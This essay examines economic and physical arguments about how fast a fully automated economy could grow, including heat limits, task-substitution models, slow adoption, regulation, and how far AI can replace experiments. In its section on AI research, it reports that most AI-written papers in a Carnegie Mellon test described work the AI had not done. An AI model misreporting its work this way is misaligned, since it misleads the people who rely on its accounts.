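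The same arithmetic applies to factories under human control. Releasing 1,200 terawatts of new heat would eventually warm the Earth by about two degrees. If factories released 100 megajoules for each kilogram they made, that much heat would allow them to produce 12,000 tonnes a second, or about 380 billion tonnes a year, roughly 200 times the weight of steel the world makes now. Producing more than that would cause more warming, however fast the machines were, unless they released less heat per kilogram.

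## Economic arguments for slower growth, and the replies

Physics would allow an automated economy to double every year or two until heat stopped it, yet most economists forecast far slower growth. Forecasts differ partly because the low ones usually cover the next decade and assume that AI takes over only some tasks, whereas the high ones assume full automation. But some economists expect growth to accelerate gradually even if machines eventually do almost everything.

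### How economists reach low forecasts

The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel prize in 2024. As *Contra Acemoglu on AI* explains, he essentially multiplies the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. The result is the rise in total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

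Acemoglu estimated that AI could meaningfully affect only 4.6% of US tasks within a decade, according to Fortune (2024). He ruled out most work that involves the physical world, such as construction and cleaning, and most work in which social interaction is central, such as psychiatry and academia. In June 2026 he still expected a total productivity gain of about 0.55% over ten years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). Dividing 0.55% by 4.6% gives an average saving of about 12% on each affected task.

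The result of this calculation depends mostly on the 4.6%. If AI instead halved the cost of 40% of tasks, the same formula would give a gain of 20%, or about 1.8% a year. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate of about 0.06 percentage points a year with Anthropic's estimate of 0.7 to 1.8 points, which applied the same framework to records of how people use Claude. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in a high figure, but the economists Aghion and Bunel also got 0.7 points after changing some of Acemoglu's inputs.

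Binder objects that forecasts like Acemoglu's assume AI will stay at its 2023 abilities for ten years. This criticism looks right for mental work. Acemoglu expected AI to have little effect on academia, but by August 2026 AI systems were producing original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics. His doubts about physical work have held up better so far, since most humanoid robots in factories are still being trialled.

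The formula also leaves out any effect of AI on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that this effect matters most, and that even a modest shift towards research that relies on computing could double productivity growth. The formula cannot describe full automation either, because it holds each task's share of the economy fixed and does not account for machines building more machines. Acemoglu's forecast is therefore evidence about the next few years of partial automation, but it provides little evidence about how fast a fully automated economy would grow.

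### Tasks that only people can do

A stronger argument for slow growth holds even if machines become very capable. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet takes as many musicians to play as it did when the composer wrote it. Factories had become far more productive, so wages had risen, and concerts had become expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. As machines make everything else cheap, the tasks that still need people take up a growing share of total spending.

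*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls such tasks weak links, because the scarcest essential task caps total output. How much they limit output depends on how easily other tasks can replace them (the elasticity of substitution). When this elasticity is below one, no amount of machine work can fully make up for missing human work.

Suppose human tasks make up 5% of all costs and machine tasks the other 95%. If H and M are the amounts of human and machine input relative to today, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, output relative to today is

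Y = [0.05 × H^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.95 × M^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At an elasticity of 0.5, this simplifies to Y = 1 ÷ (0.05/H + 0.95/M). If machine input becomes unlimited while the same people keep doing the same tasks, the second term vanishes and output rises to 20 times today's level. At an elasticity of 0.25, output rises to only about 2.7 times today's level, the cube root of 20.

| Machine input | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Human share of costs | Output at elasticity 0.25 | Human share of costs |
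|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1 | 5% | 1 | 5% |
| 10 times | 6.9 | 34% | 2.7 | 98% |
| 100 times | 16.8 | 84% | 2.7 | Nearly 100% |
| Unlimited | 20 | 100% | 2.7 | 100% |

At the lower elasticity, the first tenfold increase in machine input brings almost the whole gain, and everything after that is nearly worthless.

Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to AI that can do only some kinds of work. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5. If AI did half of all work (about a third of GDP) infinitely well, output would rise by 50% at the same elasticity, but by only 18% at their preferred elasticity of 0.3. Unlimited AI confined to computers would therefore do little for the economy, so it matters how soon robots follow.

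### Letting the workers move

These ceilings assume that nobody changes jobs. If machines took over 95% of tasks, the workers who had done them could move to the remaining 5%. If workers were spread evenly over tasks at the start, the number doing the remaining tasks could rise 20-fold, which would multiply every ceiling by 20.

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum output if workers stay | Maximum output if displaced workers move |
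|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 20 times |
| 0.25 | 2.7 times | 54 times |
| 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |

Binder's claim that production could grow 20-fold if people still had to do one task in 20 corresponds to the top row, where the elasticity is zero. Every unit of output then needs a fixed amount of human work, so the whole gain comes from moving workers into the tasks that people still have to do. Binder has therefore chosen the most pessimistic elasticity. An elasticity of 0.5 with workers fixed in place also gives a 20-fold gain, but only by coincidence.

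Binder is more optimistic about the workers, all of whom would have to learn the remaining tasks. If only a quarter could, the number of people on those tasks would rise less than sixfold. At an elasticity of zero, output would also rise less than sixfold. In an economy that doubled every year, workers would have only about four years to retrain, which is less than it takes to train as an electrician and then as a surgeon. The tasks left to people might well be the hardest to learn.

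Erdil and Besiroglu use the same formula but let workers move between tasks. They consider elasticities of 0.45 to 0.87 plausible, based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour in the United States. But those estimates probably overstate how easily one task can replace another. When wages rise, firms automate more tasks, which looks like easy substitution in the statistics even if each task remains essential. Jones and Tonetti make this distinction and use 0.3 for tasks. An elasticity of 0.3 would still allow output to rise 72-fold if workers could move freely, which is more than the 64-fold rise (six doublings) in energy use that waste heat would allow.

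A ceiling on output also doesn't determine how fast the economy grows before reaching it. A 20-fold rise within ten years would mean growth of 35% a year, above the threshold for explosive growth. The same rise over 50 years would mean about 6% a year.

### How long the last tasks take

Jones and Tonetti therefore modelled how quickly machines would take over the remaining tasks. They estimated that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. In their model, US businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth after 1950 if they had automated no new tasks from then on, because machines would have kept getting better only at tasks that no longer held back output.

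Their model projects this process forward. Automation raises output, which pays for research, which leads to more automation.

- If machines keep improving as they have across US business, annual growth per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be if growth stayed constant.
- If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth reaches almost 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

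The model includes no physical limits, but income cannot become infinite, so limits on heat or materials would have to end the second scenario earlier. The model's dates are not forecasts, since it starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual US rate.

The historical estimates are also fragile. There are no statistics on which tasks machines have taken over, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when each became automated, which they call a "heroic measurement". If automation spread half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply, the lowest gap between machines and people that fits the data for US business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

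The main reply, Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), points out that in the model each new idea improves machines at every task in the same proportion. In reality, companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where a breakthrough would be worth most. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect that a task which holds back everything else will attract more effort to automate it. Coey also notes that the model has no AI workers whose numbers grow with investment, which could directly relieve the shortage of human labour. Coey has not built a model with these features, so the size of their effect is unknown. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones assumes.

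The two sides agree that growth would be fastest near the end of automation. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if machines took over a constant share of tasks each year, growth would start slowly and become extremely fast as the last bottlenecks disappeared. Jones and Tonetti also find that growth explodes only when the last weak links are gone. Slow growth during partial automation would therefore be weak evidence about growth after full automation. The dispute is about whether the last few per cent of tasks will be automated within years, within decades or never.

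In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) argues that physical tasks could be the last to be automated. Moravec's paradox is that some things people do easily, like picking up a cup, are harder for computers than mathematics. In Bara's numerical example, machines can take over mental work after 11.5 years but physical work only after 92.

The 92-year figure seems to come from a mix-up of units. Bara cites an estimate that the world's AI chips can perform 10²² FLOP per second, but the example uses 10²² per year, which is about 30 million times less. With the right figure and the same 22% annual growth in computing, physical work becomes automatable in about six years. Bara's workforce is also only about 500,000 people. Replacing the 160 million workers in the United States would take about 35 years at 22% growth, or less than eight if computing grew 2.5-fold a year, as it has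 recently.

Even if people had to do some physical work forever, the economy in Bara's model could grow quickly. The model sets the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour at one, so enough computing can always make up for scarce labour. If physical work accounts for half of all costs and computing grows by 22% a year, output grows by about 10% a year with no increase in labour or its productivity. Bara's argument shows how workers could keep a large share of income, but it is a weaker reason to expect slow growth.

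### Slow adoption

Companies also have to put AI to use. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) accepts that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argues that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor made this case at length in *AI as Normal Technology* (AI Snake Oil). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products, and they expect the full economic effects to take decades, as electricity's did.

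Delays can arise inside a single job. Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that a programmer who writes code twice as fast still has to sit through the same meetings and wait for colleagues to review the code. Imas expects reorganisation and better tools to reduce these delays eventually. Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI is ready for every kind of work. They see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended tasks, and report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents.

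Economic data from 2025 and 2026 fit slow adoption but don't prove it. In February 2026 the economist Torsten Slok saw no sign of AI in figures for employment, productivity or inflation, according to Fortune (2026). Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford disagreed. US statisticians had just cut their estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, so the economy had grown with fewer new workers than thought. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports that he put productivity growth for the year at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the past decade, and notes that he co-founded an AI consulting firm. One year of good productivity figures could have many causes. In August, Syverson (2026) concluded that AI had clearly raised productivity in a few businesses, but that nobody could yet be certain of any effect on the whole economy.

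Binder replies that slow adoption would only postpone fast growth. Nobody knows whether AI able to do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few extra years would make little difference. Binder also expects adoption to be quicker than for earlier machines, because an AI worker could take instructions as a skilled employee does, while a factory that switched from steam to electricity had to change its layout. People have already taken up generative AI faster than they took up personal computers or the internet.

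This reply works best for new companies. An automated steelworks built on an empty site has no old routines to change, and if it made steel more cheaply than its rivals, it could grow without waiting for them to change theirs. The reply works less well where adoption depends on outsiders, such as insurers, courts or safety inspectors, who may want years of evidence before they trust a machine.

A long enough delay would also slow growth, because the total growth available on Earth is limited. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of a 10,000-fold rise in output, which over 80 years would mean growth of only about 12% a year. They think full automation would take 30 to 40 years at most once AI began to affect the economy. Over that time, the same rise would mean growth of 26% to 36% a year, a range that includes the 30% threshold.

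But if energy use rose in proportion to output, waste heat would become a serious problem after only a 60-fold rise in output. With output limited to 60 times today's, growth could average 30% a year only if the transition took less than 16 years. The argument from slow adoption is therefore stronger under a low physical ceiling than in economic models without one.

### Limited demand

Factories make money only if someone buys what they make. People spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer, and they might eventually want few extra cars or houses even if these were almost free. Companies that expected this would stop building factories long before they reached any physical limit.

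The premise is true of most individual goods, but companies and governments are buyers too. In a fast-growing economy, most steel goes to companies that make machines for other companies. Governments buy weapons and infrastructure, and rivalry could keep them building after their citizens had enough. Cheap production would also create markets for things that hardly anyone can afford now. Binder's examples are custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care.

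Consumption could also grow quickly alongside investment. In Binder's estimate, an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, and so would consumption. Consumption would rise tenfold in five and a half years, but that would still not give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American. Poor people's needs alone would therefore sustain years of demand if they had the money to buy. If machines had taken over their work, they would need income from tax-funded payments, shares in companies or gifts. Without these, demand would come mainly from the machines' owners and from governments.

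Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, show when satisfied consumers would save too little for fast growth. In standard models, this happens only if extra consumption loses its value more and more quickly as people get richer. Otherwise, high returns keep them saving to consume later. In the earlier savings formula, η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Raising η from 1.5 to ten would cut the growth rate of an automated economy from 0.32 a year to about 0.05, not far above the world's present growth rate.

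Nobody has observed how people behave when they are a hundred times richer than today's rich, so such a rise is possible. But to slow growth, it would have to affect nearly everyone who controlled machines. Otherwise, the few owners who still wanted power or grand projects would keep reinvesting while the rest stopped, and their share of the economy would grow.

### Regulation and restraint

Governments that do not want such fast growth could limit the computing power companies use to train AI, stop AI from learning from copyrighted work, or require a person to supervise it in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that mandatory supervision would create a bottleneck, since the law would still require people for some tasks that machines could do.

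Competition would make restraint hard to keep up. Binder argues that if one US state banned the robots, the factories would go to another state, and that if the United States banned them, China would gain a much larger industry. Even if the two countries agreed on a ban, every other country would be free to import or develop the machines. If a country with 1% of world output doubled its output every year while output elsewhere stayed constant, it would match all the others combined in less than seven years.

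Erdil and Besiroglu cite England as a precedent. From the 1780s to the 1840s, it banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and workers emigrated anyway, until the government gave up. This is good evidence that valuable technology spreads, but weaker evidence about restraint, because England wanted to keep the machines for itself and never tried to limit its own industry.

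States have limited technologies that would have made them richer or stronger. Many countries restrict nuclear power, and only nine have nuclear weapons. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the control of AI to be less like the regulation of nuclear power than like nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect, because AI would offer a much larger economic and military advantage. They also note that training AI gets cheaper every year, so a ban would need increasingly close surveillance.

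In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and within hours Anthropic had disabled them for every customer, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. This shows that the government could act quickly against a leading AI company, but not that a government would give up the economic benefits of AI for decades, because the restriction was temporary and aimed to control who used the models. The American towns that voted against data centres are a closer example, though they gave up only a local share of the benefits.

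An industrial explosion might be easier to restrain than AI software, because copying a model takes only a hard drive, while doubling a country's industry takes mines, power stations and thousands of building sites that satellites can see. A small country that allowed rapid robot-driven growth would also need chip-making equipment that only a few companies can supply, so the governments of the countries where those companies are based could delay it for years. Restraint would be far less stable if the United States or China refused to join, since each already has a large industry to build on.

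### How much weight the objections carry

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth and judged how likely each was to prevent it, assuming that AI could do most or all tasks.

| Objection | Likelihood that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation | Unlikely |
| Inputs that investment cannot easily expand, such as land | Unlikely |
| Slow automation | Unlikely |
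| Difficulty of making AI reliable and safe | Unlikely |
| Failure of statistics to record the growth | Unlikely |
| Research is harder than expected | Very unlikely |
| People prefer goods and services made by people | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | Very unlikely |
| Fundamental physical limits | Very unlikely |

Even so, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at only about even, given such AI. Obstacles that are each unlikely to prevent explosive growth can together make it likely that at least one will. If each of the first five objections had a one in six chance of preventing it, and they were independent, the chance that none did would be only about 40%. But the objections are not independent. Several depend on a low elasticity of substitution, so if one fails, others probably fail too. They consider any probability of explosive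 growth below 20% unreasonably low.

Their case for explosive growth depends on cheap AI workers. They calculate that output would grow by more than 30% a year if the hardware to replace one worker cost less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy invests. At Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain, the hardware costs about $15,000, so investing 20% of output would be enough. If matching a brain took ten times as much computing power, the economy would have to invest all its output. They accept that explosive growth would then look unlikely at the hardware prices they used, but they expect those prices to fall.

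Trammell and Korinek, who also expect automated production to speed up growth sharply, test the objection that land and natural resources would hold it back. In a model where output depends partly on a fixed amount of land, long-run growth equals the growth rate of technology divided by the share of income that goes to inputs nobody can accumulate. Today those inputs are labour and land, which together account for about two-thirds of income, so technology that improves by 1% a year produces annual growth of 1.5%. If machines replaced labour, leaving land as the only such input, and land accounted for 5% of income, the same technology would produce annual growth of 20%.

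This result assumes an elasticity of one between land and everything else, so more machines can always make up for a lack of land. With a lower elasticity, land would become a weak link too, and growth would eventually stop. Trammell and Korinek think this limit is far away, because people use so little of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The limit from waste heat is much closer than that comparison suggests.

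GATE, which the research group Epoch AI published in 2025, also models the development of AI itself. In GATE, spending more on computing increases the share of tasks that AI can do, which raises output and so pays for more computing. The results depend on how much computing the hardest tasks need, which is as uncertain in GATE as in every other estimate.

### How machine output can soar while GDP grows slowly

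Some of the disagreement arises because the two sides measure different things. GDP weights each product by its price, so a good that becomes very cheap soon counts for little, however much of it factories make. Jones writes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that desktop computers now contain 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive.

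Imagine that households at first spend half their income on machine-made goods and half on services that only people can provide. The output of goods doubles every year, the amount of services stays the same, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5.

| Year | Goods produced | GDP | GDP growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.60 | 20% |
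| 3 | 8 | 1.78 | 11% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.88 | 6% |
| 5 | 32 | 1.94 | 3% |
| 6 | 64 | 1.97 | 1.5% |

After six years, factories make 64 times as many goods, but GDP has not quite doubled and is growing more slowly than it does today. An economist who forecast slow GDP growth for year six and an engineer who forecast that factory production would double that year would both be right. The GDP statistics would also be accurate, because people would value another car very little compared with another hour of a nurse's time.

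The example leaves out investment, which also counts towards GDP. If the factories' owners spent most of their income on new machines, machines would stay a large part of the economy and GDP would grow much faster. GDP would lag far behind physical output only if most spending went to human services.

Trammell and Korinek describe an economy that combines both views. Machines can make more machines without human help, but consumer goods and services still need some labour. The stock of machines then grows as fast as machines can copy themselves. Consumption grows more slowly, and if labour and machines are poor substitutes in making consumer goods, it can grow only as fast as technology makes workers more productive. Industry in such an economy could become enormous while citizens became only moderately richer.

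Jones and Tonetti's model cannot produce this result, because it has a single kind of output that people can consume, invest or spend on research. A task that only people can do therefore slows the building of machines as much as it slows everything else. Their examples of such tasks include caring for a patient with dementia, teaching a kindergarten class, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. Making steel, robots or power stations requires none of the first three, but it does require electricians. If machines could not learn to do electricians' work, the number of electricians would limit how fast the factories could multiply.

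## How far intelligence can replace experiments and waiting

Binder estimates that an automated economy could double its power supply within weeks, but only with technology that would normally take decades to develop. That technology would arrive sooner if most of the engineering is thinking, which AI could do far faster, than if most of it is waiting for experiments.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, rising investment and more efficient software together multiply the effective supply of computation by about ten each year. If this continued for a decade, companies could run ten billion copies of an AI system for each one they run now, but heating a test furnace for an experiment would still take as long as it does today.

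### Steps that have to wait for one another

Suppose a team needs ten years to develop a new kind of smelter. It spends eight of them on design and calculation, and two waiting for test furnaces to heat up, run and wear out. If AI did the design and calculation ten times as fast, the project would take 2.8 years. If that work took no time, the project would still take two years. AI can therefore make a project that is 20% unavoidable waiting at most five times as fast.

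If waiting takes up a share w of a project's time and AI does the rest k times as fast, the whole project goes 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w)/k) times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

Extra equipment can shorten some of the waiting. A thousand furnaces can test a thousand alloys in the time one furnace takes to test one. This works only when no test depends on another's result. Often the first result determines what to try next, so the tests have to run one after another.

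Engineers looking for the best of 1,000 temperature settings might have to rely on week-long tests that each show only whether the best setting is higher or lower than the one tested. With one furnace, they could halve the range each week and finish in ten weeks. With nine, they could cut the range to a tenth each week and finish in three. They would need 31 furnaces to finish in two weeks and 999 to finish in one. An economy with cheap robots might well build all 999, but the tests would still take a week.

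Testing and authorising a vaccine can take much longer than designing it. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of scientists publishing the virus's genome. Human trials began in March, and US regulators authorised the vaccine in December. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved a few days out of eleven months.

### Amodei's five limits

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks how much extra intelligence helps once there is already plenty of it. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory might likewise gain little from more thinkers. Amodei lists five things that could hold back even a very intelligent AI:

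- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells grow and chemicals react no faster because someone is thinking faster.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex to predict. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so much more computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
- People impose limits through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
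- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

If errors in a forecast double every day, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten days. Complexity of this kind probably matters less for factories than for biology, because engineers can often choose designs that behave predictably, while a biologist has to work with the body as it is. A related argument is that many problems need steeply rising amounts of computing as they get larger. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern replies that AI can draw on more resources and that a small advantage in intelligence can have large effects.

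Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen as AI finds ways around them. He predicts that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. His main evidence is that a few researchers make many of the important discoveries, often later than they could have. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes.

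He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. The average pace is the same, but ten years leaves time for many more rounds of experiments that each build on the last, while independent discoveries can proceed in parallel.

Better inventions can also take less time to test. The average cancer drug adds only a few months of life, so researchers need large, slow trials to detect the benefit. Amodei thinks the COVID-19 vaccines worked so well that regulators could have approved them in about two months instead of nine. Factory engineers should likewise be able to confirm a doubling of output much sooner than a 1% improvement. Amodei's tenfold figure is a guess, based partly on his own experience as a biologist.

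### Whether a better mind needs fewer experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, expect experiments to be a weaker limit. They argue this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They accept that a mind a thousand times faster would not invent things a thousand times faster. If a three-hour shopping trip includes two hours on horseback, a car ten times as fast as the horse only cuts the trip to 72 minutes.

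But they argue that advanced AI can also reduce the time spent on experiments. It might find the answer in old data, simulate the test, or replace one slow test with many quicker, less reliable ones. It could also prepare for several possible results at once, as vaccine makers did when they produced doses before their trials had finished.

The simplest way to test whether a solar film will last a year is to run it for a year, though heating the film can shorten the test. Many chemical reactions go about twice as fast for each 10°C of extra heat, so a film kept 40°C hotter might age a year in 23 days. But the heat may cause faults that would never occur outdoors, and the test may miss faults that would. More intelligence would help engineers judge which faults matter, but they would still need some long tests to check that judgement.

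Yudkowsky and Soares's best example is Einstein's theory of gravity. In 1919, astronomers first confirmed his prediction of how much the Sun's gravity bends starlight, eight years after he first proposed such a test. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the wait did not delay real progress, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The history also supports them in another way, since Einstein's 1911 figure for the bending was only half the correct one, and he corrected it in 1915 by completing the theory, before anyone had measured the bending. But planets follow simple laws and astronomers had recorded their positions for centuries, while there is no comparable record of how a new solar film decays.

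Their other main example, the Human Genome Project, is weaker. Its scientists expected it to take 15 years and finished two years early, after using better methods to map most of the genome in the final two years. Better methods sped up the work considerably, but only after the project had run for about 11 years.

*But won't we run out of data* also points out that people learn from far less data than AI systems do, which shows that more efficient learning is possible. This is good evidence that AI could learn as efficiently as people, but weaker evidence that it could manage with far fewer experiments than people, since human engineers already learn this efficiently and still build prototypes.

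Both sides therefore agree that some waiting would remain even with faster thinking. They disagree about how much of what an inventor needs to know can be deduced from existing observations. Yudkowsky and Soares think a great deal can. Amodei thinks that some facts can't be deduced and that finding them takes some "irreducible" number of rounds of experiments. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist, also rejects the idea that a superintelligence could infer a great deal from almost no data. The answer probably varies by field. Engineers can calculate the strength of a steel beam from known physics, but they usually find out how a new bearing wears by running it.

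### Learning by making things

Factories also improve with practice, so their costs fall along a learning curve. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data for robots, so they collected estimates from other industries for their Forethought study. The last column of the table shows these estimates converted to the fall in cost with each doubling of cumulative production.

| Industry | Doublings of total production needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost with each doubling |
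|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 7% to 50% |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 24% to 50% |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 7% to 29% |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 13% to 29% |
| Farming | 2 to 10 | 7% to 29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots (an investment firm's estimate, without raw data) | 1 | 50% |

Superintelligent AI might learn more than people do from each robot it made. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that this would give a one-time gain, after which each further halving of the cost would take as many doublings of cumulative production as before. If AI learned ten times as much from each robot, for example, it would know as much after ten billion robots as people would after 100 billion.

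The size of that gain depends on how steeply costs fall with experience. Ten times the experience makes robots about 2.2 times cheaper if costs halve with every three doublings of experience, and ten times cheaper if they halve with every doubling.

One reader objected that intelligence should make the curve steeper, since modern engineers can build a safe rope bridge on the first attempt, while people without physics might have needed a thousand failures. According to the reply, a permanently steeper curve would require AI's advantage per robot to keep growing, from tenfold at first to more than a thousandfold, and it isn't clear why it would. The same reply included the possibility that AI might find much better ways to organise research and gain a 10,000-fold advantage. At three doublings per halving of cost, that would still make robots only about 22 times cheaper. If growth sped up in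 proportion, a doubling time of one year would fall to about 17 days, close to the limit Binder calculated for the power supply.

These estimates may exaggerate how much production AI would need. The figures for farming, chips and the whole economy come from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who compared progress with research effort rather than output. AI could double research effort without building any factories. For other industries, a learning curve can't separate the effects of research and production, because companies usually do more research as their output grows.

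### Evidence from AI research

Software research is the first field in which AI systems choose and run many of the experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well they choose, using eight AI research problems such as selecting training data for a language model. The AI system being tested could only propose experiments and interpret the results. A second AI system wrote the code and ran one experiment at a time on a single H100 chip, for up to 40 hours of computing. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a problem, and the best human attempt at each problem became the standard.

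Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. If an expert needed 40 hours of experiments to reach a result, the model could match it in about 17 hours. Because the experiments ran one after another, this shortened the wait. A similar gain would cut the smelter project's two years of tests to about ten months and raise its maximum speed-up from 5 times to 11.5 times.

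The efficiency with which the best models reach good answers has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether thinking could replace experiments, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. They made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments instead of sitting idle. It began to predict results and read more widely. Its efficiency rose by 38% for 53% more money, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the true gain could be zero. Models have also become better at predicting the scores of experiments, closing about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction. If the trend continues, they would close 90% of it around 2030.

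Each problem had a clear score that usually took less than ten minutes to calculate, which is an important advantage for AI. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of two models fell by half or slightly more, although four problems are too few to be sure of the effect. None of the 540 AI solutions they classified, and none of the experts' solutions, contained a component that was new to the research literature.

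Choosing what to study is a separate skill, and AI is worse at it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, asking them to pick the better one in each pair. The best reported model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for a coin toss.

Results from real work at OpenAI are uneven too. Between March and October 2026, the share of four-to-eight-hour research tasks that its agents finished alone rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing software to run finished models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the improvement may reflect changes in which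 tasks researchers delegated, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Naam finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of task these agents can do reliably grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts had implied.

Amdahl's law applies inside OpenAI as well. As agents take over more of the work, the tasks they can't do take up more of the researchers' time, and computing for experiments may become scarcer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). According to *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, researchers also use up the easy ideas first, so with a fixed number of chips, progress would slow even if they chose every experiment perfectly.

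In open-ended research, poor judgement has so far limited AI systems more than lack of time. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents had six days to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day, often because of poor or artificial data, and left more than half their budget for AI use unspent. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results.

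Carnegie Mellon University researchers gave nine AI systems 15 open problems in fields including plasma physics and materials science, with no time limit, according to Inc. Russia. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions set by the scientists who posed the problems, and about 114 failed a check for scientific honesty, mostly because they described work that the AI had not done. Longer attempts were no better, as GPT-6 Astra, which ranked first, took a median of 1.3 hours, while a much weaker system averaged 19.5 hours. GPT-6 Astra also judged the papers, and human scientists agreed with its quality verdicts only about two-thirds of the time, so the exact ranking is doubtful.

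### From software to factories

These results suggest that AI can already make some experiments unnecessary, at least where a test is quick and its result is clear. Fewer tests of industrial processes are like this. A new smelting process usually has to work in a laboratory, then in a pilot plant and then at full size, and each larger stage may reveal problems that did not appear in the smaller one. Engineers could start building the full-sized plant before the pilot finishes, but they would have to rebuild it if the pilot failed.

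Faster computing alone would often shorten an experiment only slightly. Coding agents helped build a program that cut quality checks on a large genetic dataset from 15.5 hours to 15 minutes, according to The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*. If the cells behind that data took ten days to grow, this 60-fold speedup would shorten the whole experiment by only 6%. Much of the human work also moved from writing code to checking it.

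Robotics may be more like software than smelting is, because AI can practise some movements in simulation and robots can share what they learn. A fleet of 100,000 robots gathers more than 11 years of experience every hour. Robots could therefore learn to grip a new part very quickly, but finding out whether the gripper lasts five years would still be slow. An economy that built equipment to last only a year would avoid many of its longest tests.

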